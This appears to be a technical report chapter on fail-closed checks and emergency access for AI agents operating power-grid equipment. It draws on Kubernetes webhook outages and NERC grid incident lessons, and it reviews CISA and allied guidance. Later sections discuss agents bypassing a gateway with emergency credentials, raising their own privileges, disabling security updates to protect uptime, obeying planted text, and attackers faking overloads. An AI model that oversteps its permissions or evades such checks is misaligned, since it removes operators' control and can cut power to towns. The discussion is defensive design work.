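He and Yu, Fernandez and Fatmi all designed their checks to refuse risky actions when part of the check is unreachable, but they barely tested how those refusals affect the system behind the check. Companies have discovered some of the effects by accident while using Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a cluster of computers. Operators can set Kubernetes to require approval from a separate checker before it accepts a change. If the checker fails, the cluster may refuse the changes needed to fix the problem. Control centres on the North American grid have had similar trouble with firewalls, login servers and antivirus software. The Kubernetes and grid evidence concerns ordinary software, but a gateway for agents would depend on the same kinds of parts.

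### How a request passes an admission webhook

Every change to a Kubernetes cluster, such as starting a program or altering a network setting, goes through its API server. The server authenticates the requester and checks its authorization. It may then call an admission webhook, a separate program reached over the network. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains that operators choose which create, update or delete requests the server sends to a webhook. A mutating webhook can edit the request, while a validating webhook can only accept or refuse it.

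The API server sends the webhook a description of the request and waits up to 10 seconds by default for an answer, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. If none comes, a setting called the failure policy determines what the server does. It refuses the request if the policy is "Fail" (fail closed) and lets it continue without that check if the policy is "Ignore" (fail open). The default is "Fail", according to Cisco.

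A failed webhook blocks changes but doesn't stop programs that are already running, so the cluster can look healthy until something has to restart. If an agent's gateway on a grid failed, the lines would keep carrying power, so the failure would likewise go unnoticed until somebody needed to switch one.

NVIDIA uses such webhooks in Dynamo, its software for serving AI models, and recommends in its documentation that they fail closed in every environment. It allows "Ignore" only briefly during an incident, and advises staff to pause changes meanwhile, restore "Fail" as soon as the webhook recovers, and audit everything the cluster admitted without a check. This suits a cluster, where staff can often find and remove a bad setting afterwards. On a grid, the town would already have lost power by the time an audit could identify the command that opened breaker 4.

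Failing open doesn't always let a request through. SysEleven, a cloud provider, warns that the most common Kubernetes client library times out after 30 seconds. If the webhook's timeout is also 30 seconds, as it was by default in older versions, the client may cancel the request just as the server moves to ignore the failure. The current default of 10 seconds mostly avoids this, but Kubernetes calls mutating webhooks one after another, so three unresponsive ones could still use up the 30 seconds.

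### An upgrade that destroyed healthy machines

In *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage*, Egan recounts how the consultancy Jetstack lost a customer's development cluster during a routine upgrade. The cluster used the policy engine Open Policy Agent as a validating webhook. Jetstack had done the same upgrade on another test environment earlier that day without trouble.

This time the upgrade reached its 20-minute limit before it finished. One of the cluster's API servers had to update a small settings record before it could pass its health check. The update needed the webhook's approval, but the webhook wasn't responding, so the server failed its health check, restarted and failed again.

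The cluster's automatic repair then made things worse. The machines that ran customers' programs could not report that they were healthy because the API was available only intermittently. Google's cloud service treats about ten minutes without a report as a fault, so it began to delete and recreate the machines repeatedly. Every team using the cluster lost service, although the original fault was in one checker.

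Engineers restored the cluster by deleting the webhook's configuration when the API briefly responded. Afterwards they limited the webhook to the two types of object their policy covered, and to the parts of the cluster where developers had access. They also added a probe that restarts the policy engine if it stops responding. They considered turning off automatic repair but kept it on. Egan does not say how long the outage lasted in total.

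Automatic recovery has also prolonged trouble in grid control centres. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* lists a 2015 case in which one fault triggered a 47-minute reboot of every server and workstation. In a 2016 case, the control software kept switching between backup servers in a loop. A utility that lets software restart an agent's gateway should therefore limit how many restarts the software can attempt before calling a person.

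### A checker that needs its own approval

Another cluster failed in February 2026 because the path to its checker depended on the checker's approval. zwindler (2026), in *Kyverno killed my API Server. Again*, describes a team that upgraded a staging cluster from version 1.32 to 1.34. It used Kyverno, a policy checker, and had set it to fail closed. The new version of Kubernetes stores the cluster's range of internal network addresses as an object, which the API server creates the first time it starts. That produced a loop:

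1. The API server tried to create the address object.
2. Kyverno had to approve the object.
3. The API server could reach Kyverno only through the cluster's internal network.
4. The network could not start until the object existed.

The log shows the refusal less than six milliseconds after the attempt. The API server then crashed and restarted repeatedly, with the same result each time.

The team had an emergency credential for deleting Kyverno's webhook but couldn't use it, because it worked only through the API server, which was down. A colleague got in through separate emergency access to the machine's operating system and started the API server with validating webhooks turned off. The network came up, Kyverno started, and the team turned the check back on. zwindler doesn't report how long this took.

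The permanent fix was to exempt two types of network object from Kyverno's check. The team had already exempted the section of the cluster that holds Kubernetes' own programs, but that exemption didn't cover the new address object, which belongs to no section. An upgrade can therefore create a recovery task that nobody has planned for.

Simpler loops are common enough to appear in manuals. The Kubebuilder guide for programmers who extend Kubernetes warns about webhooks that check every new pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program. The webhook also runs in a pod, so if every copy stops, none is left to approve the first replacement. The usual fix is to exempt the webhook's own pods from the check. Defense Unicorns' *Istiod and Pepr Startup Failures Due to Webhook Dependencies* explains how to manually break a loop between two checkers that need each other's approval to start. Both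 can get stuck after a restart or an upgrade.

These loops do no harm while everything is running, so normal operation doesn't reveal them. Engineers can look for them by drawing an arrow from each component to everything it needs in order to start. If the arrows form a closed loop, the system may not restart after a complete stop.

On a grid, the circular dependency could involve the power supply. Suppose the substation that powers the gateway's building goes dead, and the utility relies on an agent to re-energize it. The agent needs approval from a gateway that depends on that substation for power. Batteries and a generator can keep the gateway running, but only while they last. Even when power returns, backup equipment may not start by itself. According to the title of a 2016 lesson in NERC's guide, redundant systems may not start from cold unless every part is intact. This restriction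 is meant to keep two machines from both acting as the primary.

### How security software blinded control centres

A control centre monitors and operates its part of the grid through an energy management system (EMS). NERC publishes accounts of failures as "Lessons Learned", and these seven failures involved a security check or the equipment that enforces one.

| Published | What failed | What operators lost | Duration |
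|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A missing firewall rule blocked the backup login server | Monitoring and control | More than 30 minutes |
| 2013 | Intrusion-prevention software blocked parts of the operating system | Some monitoring and control | More than 30 minutes |
| 2016 | A firewall patch disrupted communication | Data links with other organizations | More than 30 minutes |
| 2017 | An update to authentication software went wrong | Remote monitoring and control | 51 minutes |
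| 2018 | Two firewalls reached the same hidden time limit | Contact with remote terminal units | Not stated |
| 2022 | Antivirus software froze the servers | The whole EMS | 31 minutes, then 81 minutes |
| 2023 | A pair of firewalls switched over only partly | Monitoring | More than 30 minutes |

NERC's *Loss of EMS* (2013) describes the closest match to a false denial under default deny. Staff took a local authentication server out of service for planned maintenance. Login requests should have gone to a remote server, but somebody had accidentally deleted the firewall rule that allowed this traffic. Operators could not log in to the EMS until staff brought the local server back.

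Deleting the firewall rule caused no visible damage until the backup was needed. The company had let engineers approve supposedly low-risk firewall changes by analysis alone. It now requires a full test plan for every change. It also installed a second authentication server at the primary control centre. NERC recommends putting such a server behind the same firewall as the first, so that switching between them needs no firewall rule.

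Testing on the day of a change can still miss a false denial. NERC's *SCADA Failure Resulting in Reduced Monitoring Functionality* (2013) describes intrusion-prevention software that began to block core parts of the operating system several days after a policy change, when the servers happened to run certain processes in a particular order. Rebooting helped only briefly. Servers at the backup control centre took over some of the work, and the company sent staff to key substations and power plants in case they had to operate equipment there.

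Antivirus software caused the longest failure in the table. NERC's *Loss of Energy Management System Functionality due to Server Resource Deadlock* (2022) describes servers that stopped responding while their processor, memory and disk readings stayed normal, so the automatic switch to backup servers never started. Staff at regional centres watched the substations through separate systems. The regional reliability coordinator told the operators the imbalance between supply and demand every ten minutes, and the operators dispatched power plants by hand.

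The antivirus vendor first blamed a faulty signature, the pattern the software uses to recognize malware. The company installed a new one, and five days later the servers froze again. The fault was actually in the antivirus engine and had not appeared in testing because the test servers handled far fewer files. A gateway could hang in the same way, so its monitor should regularly send a harmless request and check the answer instead of relying on processor load.

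The firewall patch showed that complying with the CIP standards does not ensure reliability. One remedy in NERC's *ICCP Communication Failure Due to Firewall Patch Update* (2016) was to identify every device that could significantly affect operations, including those outside the scope of the standards, and to plan any work on them as carefully as work on the devices the standards cover.

### A thin record

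NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 220 reported failures, with 88 in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020. The median duration was about an hour each year, and none of the failures led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply. This record is reassuring about short failures in which people can still use a telephone and relays still work, but less so about a utility that has handed an urgent task to an agent and given nobody else the means to do it.

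NERC traced 67 of the 203 failures it analysed to management and organization, a category that includes poor planning and change control. NERC's *Industry Advisory* had named software failure, testing and change management as the recurring themes in an earlier set of 20 outages. These figures cover all kinds of failure, from power supplies to errors in grid models, so they can't show how often a security check was the cause.

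NERC's guide summarizes 104 lessons published from 2015 to March 2024. Six of the summaries describe a failure of a firewall, an authentication system or antivirus software. Five are in the table. In the sixth, an attacker exploited a flaw in firewalls to make them reboot, causing interruptions of less than five minutes. None of the summaries mentions an expired certificate. NERC picks cases for what they teach, so six out of 104 is not a failure rate.

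The titles of NERC's incident lessons are a poor guide to causes. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) summarizes a lesson about a "communication failure" between control centres, with cases that include a firewall that went down during work on its backup power supply and an encrypted link that failed for unknown reasons. Control Global's *Why won't NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?* criticizes NERC for playing down the cyber side of such incidents. The two lessons in NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) concern a switch to backup control software and a telecommunications failure, and neither title mentions a security check.

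The record has probably become less complete since April 2019, when a revised standard made clear that utilities must report only a complete loss of monitoring or control that lasts at least 30 minutes. NERC thinks this explains part of the fall in its counts. Utilities can report partial failures voluntarily, but the 30-minute threshold applies there too, as the operating manual of the Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2026), shows. A check that refused everything for 29 minutes would fall below the threshold, as would one that wrongly refused a single urgent command but otherwise worked.

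### Three services at 99.9 percent

Suppose a gateway consults three services for every request: one that verifies the agent's attestation, one that holds the policy, and one that supplies the state of the grid. Each is available 99.9 percent of the time, which means it is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If they fail independently and the gateway fails closed, the check works only when all three do:

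0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

The check is therefore available 99.7 percent of the time, and the gateway refuses everything for the other 0.3 percent, or about 26 hours a year.

If each outage lasted an hour, close to the median in NERC's analysis, one gateway would have 26 outages a year. By comparison, all the utilities that reported to NERC in 2020 had 58 EMS failures in total. The comparison is rough, because the three services might fail more often and more briefly, and utilities don't report every failure, but 99.9 percent availability is still much worse than it sounds for something that every command depends on.

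### Failures that arrive together

The calculation assumes that the services fail independently and that none of them is more likely to fail during a grid emergency. Neither assumption holds in a blackout, which can cut power to the servers, the network between them and the substation's measurements at once. In a 2017 case in NERC's guide, a disturbance in the grid's frequency made a control centre's backup power supply shut down. The operators' workstations and servers went off, and staff had to evacuate the centre.

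The yearly figure doesn't show this. Suppose emergencies take up 20 hours a year. If the check failed independently of them, it would be down for less than four minutes of those 20 hours on average. If 10 of its 26 hours of downtime fell during emergencies, it would be down for half of the emergency time, even though it was still available 99.7 percent of the year. A utility should therefore ask how likely the check is to work during a blackout, because a supplier's annual figure doesn't measure that.

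Spare equipment can share a weakness too. NERC's *Firewall Failure After Time Limit Exceeded* (2018) describes a security patch with a fault that stopped a firewall after 213.5 days of continuous running. The main firewall and its backup had been running for a similar time, so both failed, and the control centre lost contact with its remote terminal units. About two months earlier, the vendor had published a warning in a blog post, but the company gave priority to security bulletins. Restarting the two firewalls on different dates would have kept them from reaching the limit together.

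*The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)*, a talk about cluster incidents, describes two copies of Kyverno that ran on different machines, as the rules required. Both machines happened to be in the same failure zone, a part of the cloud that can go down as a unit, and that zone went down. NERC's *Loss of Monitoring or Control Capacity due to Power Supply Failure* (2019) describes a main and a backup firewall switch that drew power through the same transfer switch.

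### What spares, caches and exemptions restore

If each of the three services has an independent spare that can take over at once, a service is down only when both copies are. The probability of that is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which amounts to about 32 seconds of downtime a year. Across all three services, the gateway would be unable to check requests for about 95 seconds a year instead of 26 hours.

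If a tenth of each copy's downtime has a cause that takes out both copies, such as a bad patch or a shared power supply, each pair is down for about 0.01 percent of the year, and the three pairs together for about 2.6 hours. That is a hundred times longer than if the copies failed independently. Separate power supplies, separate telecommunications routes and staggered updates may therefore reduce downtime more than a third copy would.

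Spares also help only if one working copy is enough. In one of the 2019 power-supply cases, NERC found that field equipment needed communication devices at both the primary and the backup control centre, so losing the primary centre's devices cut off the field even though the backup's still worked. Requiring two checkers to approve every command has the same effect. If each is available 99.9 percent of the time, both are available together only 99.8 percent of the time. Requiring both does give better protection against a hijacked checker, because an intruder would need to control both to approve a command.

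A local cache lets the gateway keep working from its last good copy of the policy and its last attestation result. If both stay valid through every outage, only a loss of grid measurements can stop the check, and the expected downtime falls from 26 hours to about 9. However, a permission withdrawn during an outage stays in force at the gateway, as does the approval of an agent that somebody has tampered with since its last attestation. Deciding how long the cached copies should last is the same difficult choice as setting a credential's lifetime for when its issuer is down. Instruments at the substation are a better backup for the measurements than a cache, which would be dangerous because grid flows change so quickly.

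It may be safest to exempt some tasks from the central check. Google Cloud flags any webhook that could intercept requests in the sections of a cluster that hold Kubernetes' own programs, and Cisco warns that forgetting this exemption can bring down the whole cluster. But an intruder who can place a program in an exempt section avoids the check too. Operators therefore have to restrict who can write there and keep the exemption as narrow as the one in zwindler's fix, which covers two object types.

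A grid operator could exempt a few tasks that restore power to the control system or keep voltage within limits. A device in the substation should still apply a fixed rule to each, such as letting an agent switch in a reactor only when a local instrument shows that the voltage is too high. Disconnecting a town would not be exempt, so if the gateway were down, a person would have to do it through a separate emergency account.

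Engineers can test this by shutting the checker down on purpose, first while the rest of the system is running and then as part of a restart from a complete stop. The first test shows which tasks the exemptions miss, and the second exposes any loops. Both tests need a copy of the system with realistic traffic, since the antivirus fault appeared only on busy servers.

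## Emergency access in US and allied guidance, with a worked example

The team that Kyverno locked out of its own cluster recovered because a colleague had access that did not depend on the failed checker. US agencies advise operators of control systems to prepare emergency access, and they and their allies have published separate advice on AI agents. Almost all of this advice is voluntary, so each utility has to decide when refusing a command is more dangerous than admitting it.

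### What the agencies recommend

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), published with four other US departments and agencies, calls emergency access "non-negotiable". CISA is concerned that overly strict checks could endanger safety, performance or reliability. It asks operators to document the emergency procedure beforehand, and suggests time-limited, strictly audited break-glass accounts.

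CISA also asks operators to design each network zone to keep its critical functions running without outside networks. If a substation can hold its own voltage when the control centre is unreachable, staff are much less likely to need an emergency account when a gateway fails.

For equipment too old to check a credential, CISA recommends compensating controls, which are protections placed around the device. A utility could put an old relay in a locked building, let only one intermediate computer connect to it, and require a second proof of identity to log in to that computer. CISA also advises against connecting the identity systems of the office and control networks, so that a stolen office password doesn't give access to both.

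The guide's section on containing an intruder also warns that cutting off an infected zone can stop the process it controls, so security staff should agree with operators on which functions can continue in isolation and for how long. A compromised safety network may justify shutting down a plant, because a financial loss is better than an accident, but an intruder on a disconnected engineering workstation probably doesn't justify a shutdown. CISA wants the plan to name the people authorized to disconnect systems, and wants operators to review it every quarter and test it at least once a year.

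For AI, the main document is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries co-wrote. They conclude that language models should almost certainly not make decisions about physical safety in OT, because they can invent plausible but false information. A language model that ranks maintenance jobs would therefore be acceptable, but one that decides whether an overloaded line stays in service probably would not.

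The nine agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved. They prefer designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access back in. An agent connected that way can advise but can't open a breaker. If an AI system acts, the log should record the action under an identity separate from those of users and ordinary machines. Operators should be able to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance can get before they do so.

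The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is stricter. Agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote it, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It recommends using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, rules out using them to switch power lines. It also applies default deny to identity by recommending that operators keep a registry of trusted agents, refuse any agent or key that isn't in it, and regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running.

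Under this guidance, agents must not change their own privileges, and when uncertain they should by default stop and refer the case to a person. Stopping is usually safe in an office, but an agent that stops halfway through a switching plan on a power grid may leave a town supplied by a single line.

NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Several of its ten practices would suit a utility. It recommends a strict list of permitted network connections where possible, a monitored gateway for any access the agent needs, and a way to terminate the agent quickly. It also advises organizations to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, so a utility that follows it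 shouldn't leave an emergency password in a settings file that an agent can read.

The most recent advice, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), concerns agents used by attackers. The alert, dated 30 November, reports numerous intrusions in which language-model agents automated part of the work. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. CISA does not say whether any of these intrusions reached control equipment. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

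According to the alert, the attackers' tools use familiar techniques and vulnerabilities but let attackers reach more targets, faster. CISA therefore repeats familiar advice, such as least privilege and network segmentation. It also tells organizations to designate people who may carry out containment measures approved and tested in advance.

This preparation matters most where few people are on duty. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos about the person who gets an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility. That person may have to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. A utility can list in advance what is safe to disconnect, with help from the engineers who know which pump depends on which controller.

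### Advice and binding rules

None of these documents creates a legal duty for a private utility.

| Subject | Date | Main audience | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in OT | 3 December 2025 | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Voluntary |
| Zero trust in OT | 29 April 2026 | US government organizations with OT | Recommendations |
| AI agents | 1 May 2026 | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | Recommendations |
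| Incidents involving agents | October 2026 | Organizations that train or evaluate agents | Voluntary |
| Intrusions by AI agents | 30 November 2026 | Organizations defending their networks | Information only |

The November alert refers to BOD 26-04, a directive on how to prioritize security updates. The directive is binding on federal civilian agencies, and CISA offers it to other organizations as a method to copy.

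The CIP standards still bind large utilities in North America, and guidance that calls something "non-negotiable" doesn't override them. CIP-005's default-deny rule has no exception for CIP Exceptional Circumstances, so an emergency account that connects from outside the electronic security perimeter needs a permitted route through the firewall before the emergency. The utility can list that route like any other and give "emergency access" as the reason.

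### Who uses emergency access, and for how long

CISA leaves the details of emergency access to the operator. Suppose the gateway has refused a dispatcher's legitimate request to open breaker 4. A workable procedure could look like this:

1. **Invocation:** The shift supervisor decides that waiting would be dangerous and opens the emergency account in his own name. A second person confirms by telephone if one answers within a minute.
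2. **Scope:** The account can operate equipment in one substation. It can't change the gateway's policy, relay settings, logs or other accounts.
3. **Expiry:** Access ends after an hour. The supervisor gets a warning ten minutes before and can renew it.
4. **Alert:** Security staff learn of the use immediately, and a copy of every command goes to a log outside the control network.
5. **Review:** The next day, someone who wasn't involved compares the log with what happened on the grid. Staff change the password and correct the rule that caused the refusal.

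Each step involves a compromise. Always requiring two people would protect better against a dishonest supervisor, but it would fail in a control room with one person on duty. A one-hour limit with no renewal would have expired during the longer outages in Ukraine in 2015. The narrow scope means a regional emergency needs several accounts, or one broader account that the utility guards more closely.

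The emergency account bypasses the gateway's identity and permission checks. It should not bypass protective relays or the interlocks that prevent physically dangerous switching, because those devices don't depend on the gateway and should still work when it fails.

The account also has to work when the usual systems, such as the central identity server, have failed. The substation or the backup control centre should therefore be able to verify the supervisor's emergency password locally, for example with a hardware key from a locked cabinet. CISA notes that existing control systems often use physical access as a second proof of identity. However, a device that verifies keys locally may still accept one that the utility has cancelled, so staff should count the keys regularly and replace them if there is any doubt about them.

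Emergency access also stops working as a safeguard if people use it every day. At the 0.3 percent rate of false denials in Microsoft's cloud network, a gateway that handled 1,000 legitimate requests a day would wrongly refuse three of them. If staff used the emergency account each time, the security team would soon ignore the alerts. Most wrong refusals can wait for an ordinary policy correction, as long as it doesn't take days. CISA similarly warns that if access granted only when needed arrives too slowly, staff will build unofficial routes.

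### Why intruders want the emergency account

An intruder with an emergency account can get past the gateway, which would stop him if he had only an ordinary account. The utility has also made sure that the emergency account works during an outage. Staff may take longer to notice that someone has stolen a credential they use once a year than one they use every morning.

An intruder may not have to find the emergency credential himself. Suppose he already controls a dispatcher's workstation, as the intruders did in Ukraine in 2015. He blocks the dispatcher's normal login and waits. The dispatcher concludes that the identity server has failed, fetches the emergency password and types it into the workstation, where the intruder records it. A separate computer reserved for emergencies makes stealing the credential much harder. So does a hardware key that never reveals its secret, although an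 intruder on the same machine could still send commands while the key is connected.

Emergencies also make people less suspicious. A caller who says he is with a repair crew and needs the password immediately is more convincing during a storm. The control room should call back on a number it already has, and no procedure should let anyone give out the password by telephone.

Detecting misuse is difficult because legitimate emergency work looks like an attack. CISA advises organizations to watch for bursts of activity and disabled security tools as signs of an automated intrusion. A supervisor who bypasses the gateway and disconnects 20 feeders would trigger both warnings. If the detection software blocked his session, it would create a second false denial during the emergency. The software could more safely alert a person in another building, who can call the control room and ask whether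 the supervisor is really working there. If he isn't, that person needs the authority and the means to end the session.

### Whether an agent should invoke it

CISA's April guide is about people and doesn't mention agents using emergency access. One argument for allowing it is that an agent runs around the clock, may detect an overload within seconds, and receives the gateway's refusal immediately, while the people who could act for it may be busy with many other alarms.

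Emergency access depends on someone independent of the agent judging that the check is wrong. If the agent can make that judgement about its own request, the gateway restrains it only when it agrees with the refusal. An agent that decides to open the breaker because of a false reading would also conclude from that reading that the refusal was an error.

An agent that invoked emergency access would also be raising its own privileges, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents must not do. They give the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent judged on how quickly it relieves overloads would have a similar reason to declare emergencies.

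An agent should therefore never hold an emergency credential or be able to invoke one. When the gateway refuses a command, the agent can still raise an alarm that shows the dispatcher the command, the reason for the refusal and the readings behind the request. The dispatcher then decides whether to send the command, under his own name. If a line can carry its overload for 15 minutes, there is time for this.

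For faster problems, the utility can rely on narrow permissions that engineers have tested in advance, such as the one for switching in a reactor when the voltage is too high. The agent then doesn't have to decide whether there is an emergency.

A utility also needs to know what to do if an agent finds an emergency credential and uses it anyway. NIST and its partners would call this a control incident, which they define as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's controls. If planted text had told the agent to use the credential, they would count the action as instructed. It would then not be a control incident by itself, but it could still be an ordinary security incident. The distinction helps investigators find the cause but makes little difference during the incident, because the dispatcher has to stop the agent either way and something else has to take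 over its work.

### Falling back on people

Manual operation can mean that a dispatcher sends the command from the control room by a route that doesn't use the gateway, which might take five minutes. It can also mean that a crew drives to the substation and operates the breaker there, which could take an hour. If the fault has also cut the remote connection, only the crew can operate the breaker, and a line that can carry its overload for 15 minutes will have tripped before they arrive.

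According to The IT Nerd, a SANS survey found that 15 percent of organizations said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. This is weak evidence because the figure is second-hand and unconfirmed, and it reflects respondents' opinions of their own organizations rather than test results. Even if it is accurate, the other 85 percent may include many that could operate manually for a day, or run part of their equipment that way for longer. The figure is more relevant to a gateway that stays down for days than to a single refused breaker command.

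The CISA principles on AI warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. The remedies include training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading or the sound and vibration of a machine. Operators should also include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their incident plans. A utility could practise by taking its agent out of service for one shift a month and timing how long the dispatchers take to do the same tasks, which would be better evidence of their skills than a survey.

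The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, calls for US AI policy to make keeping services running during disruptions a central aim. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. For an individual utility, the value of a fallback depends on how quickly it works and how much damage it avoids. A rough calculation can show how these two factors should affect the gateway's decisions.

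### An invented example with costs

The amounts and probabilities in this example are invented. An agent sends a request to open breaker 4, and the gateway must admit or refuse it. Let *p* be the chance that the request is harmful, *H* the loss from admitting a harmful request, and *B* the loss from refusing a legitimate one.

If the gateway admits the request, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. If it refuses, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *B*, because a refusal costs something only when the request was legitimate. Admitting is cheaper if

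*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

which is the same as

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a harmful command could cause a blackout costing $100 million, while a wrong refusal on an ordinary day costs $50,000. The gateway should then admit a request only if the probability of harm is below 50,000 / 100,050,000, which is about 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

| Situation | *p* | *B* | Limit | Expected loss if admitted | Expected loss if refused | Decision |
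|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, no attestation | 0.001 | $50,000 | 0.0005 | $100,000 | $49,950 | Refuse |
| Ordinary day, attested agent | 0.0001 | $50,000 | 0.0005 | $10,000 | $49,995 | Admit |
| Overloaded line, no attestation | 0.001 | $1 million | 0.0099 | $100,000 | $999,000 | Admit |
| Overloaded line, quick human fallback | 0.001 | $54,750 | 0.00055 | $100,000 | $54,695 | Refuse |

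In the second row, attestation makes the request safe enough to admit by reducing *p* to a tenth of its earlier value, which requires catching about nine in ten harmful requests. This is plausible if nearly all of them come from stolen keys or tampered software. But if half come from the approved agent after it has read a false measurement or planted text, attestation can't catch those, and *p* falls only to about 0.0005. That is almost exactly the limit, so attestation alone would no longer determine whether the request is safe enough to admit.

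In the third row, the line behind the breaker is overloaded and a wrong refusal would cost $1 million. The limit rises to about 0.0099, nearly 20 times the ordinary limit. The gateway should now admit a request it would have refused an hour earlier, even though the agent has provided no new evidence about itself.

The last row adds a dispatcher who can see the refusal and open the breaker himself. Suppose he manages this in time in 95 percent of cases, and the short delay costs $5,000. In the other 5 percent, the utility loses the full $1 million. The average loss from a wrong refusal is then

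0.95 × $5,000 + 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $54,750

The limit falls to about 0.00055, and the gateway should refuse again. A utility with a fast and reliable fallback can therefore keep a strict gateway even during an overload. But if the dispatcher acted in time in fewer than about 90 percent of cases, admitting the request would again be the better choice, so the right setting might differ between a full day shift and one tired person at night. The dispatcher also needs evidence of his own, because if he sees the same false reading as the agent, he may open the breaker himself despite the refusal.

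Reducing the possible damage also helps. If the utility limited the agent to breakers whose misuse could cost at most $10 million, the ordinary limit would rise from about 0.0005 to 0.005, and the gateway could then admit the agent even without attestation. This shows the value of least privilege, since a narrower permission lowers the cost of both kinds of error.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. A utility would need about 30,000 consecutive harmless requests to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 is harmful. Even that record would be weak evidence about the risk from an intruder who arrives the following week. The formula is still useful for comparing situations, because engineers can usually estimate *B* and *H* better than *p* and can check which assumptions would change the decision.

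The cheaper choice can still be too dangerous. If the utility admits 1,000 requests a year like the one in the second row, it should expect a $100 million loss about once every ten years. Admitting them is still cheaper on average, because refusing all 1,000 would cost about $50 million every year. A utility that can't afford either has to improve the evidence, reduce the possible damage or build a better fallback.

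### When an attacker stages the emergency

In the third row, an intruder has a reason to make the line look overloaded. If he falsifies the current reading, the gateway raises *B* to $1 million and admits a request it would normally refuse. The gateway should adjust *p* as well as *B*, because an apparent emergency is also evidence that somebody may be staging one.

Suppose that out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are legitimate, so *p* is 0.001 as before. Real overloads accompany 2 percent of the legitimate requests, or 1,998. The intruder fakes an overload for all 100 harmful requests. The gateway therefore receives 2,098 requests with an apparent overload, and 100 of them are harmful. Among these requests *p* is about 0.048, nearly five times the emergency limit of 0.0099, so the gateway should refuse them.

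A second instrument with a separate connection can bring the chance of harm below the emergency limit. If it confirms every real overload and the intruder can falsify both readings for only 10 of his 100 requests, then 2,008 requests come with a confirmed overload, and 10 of those are harmful. The chance of harm falls to about 0.005, so the gateway can admit the request. In this example, the second instrument improves the grid's safety as much as attestation did on the ordinary day.

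The agent must never supply the value of *B*. Engineers should set the ordinary and emergency limits in advance, and the gateway should choose between them using measurements the agent can't alter. Otherwise an intruder who controls the agent, or an agent that acts too readily, could get almost any command admitted by describing the situation as urgent.

An intruder could also create a real emergency, for example by opening a parallel line so that the remaining one overloads. Both instruments would then confirm the overload. The gateway should apply the emergency limit only to commands that a grid model shows would relieve the overload, and keep the ordinary limit for all others. That stops the intruder from using an overload in the north to disconnect a town in the south. If the only way to save the line is to disconnect the town it supplies, the gateway can no longer protect that town,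 because the intruder did the damage by opening the first line.
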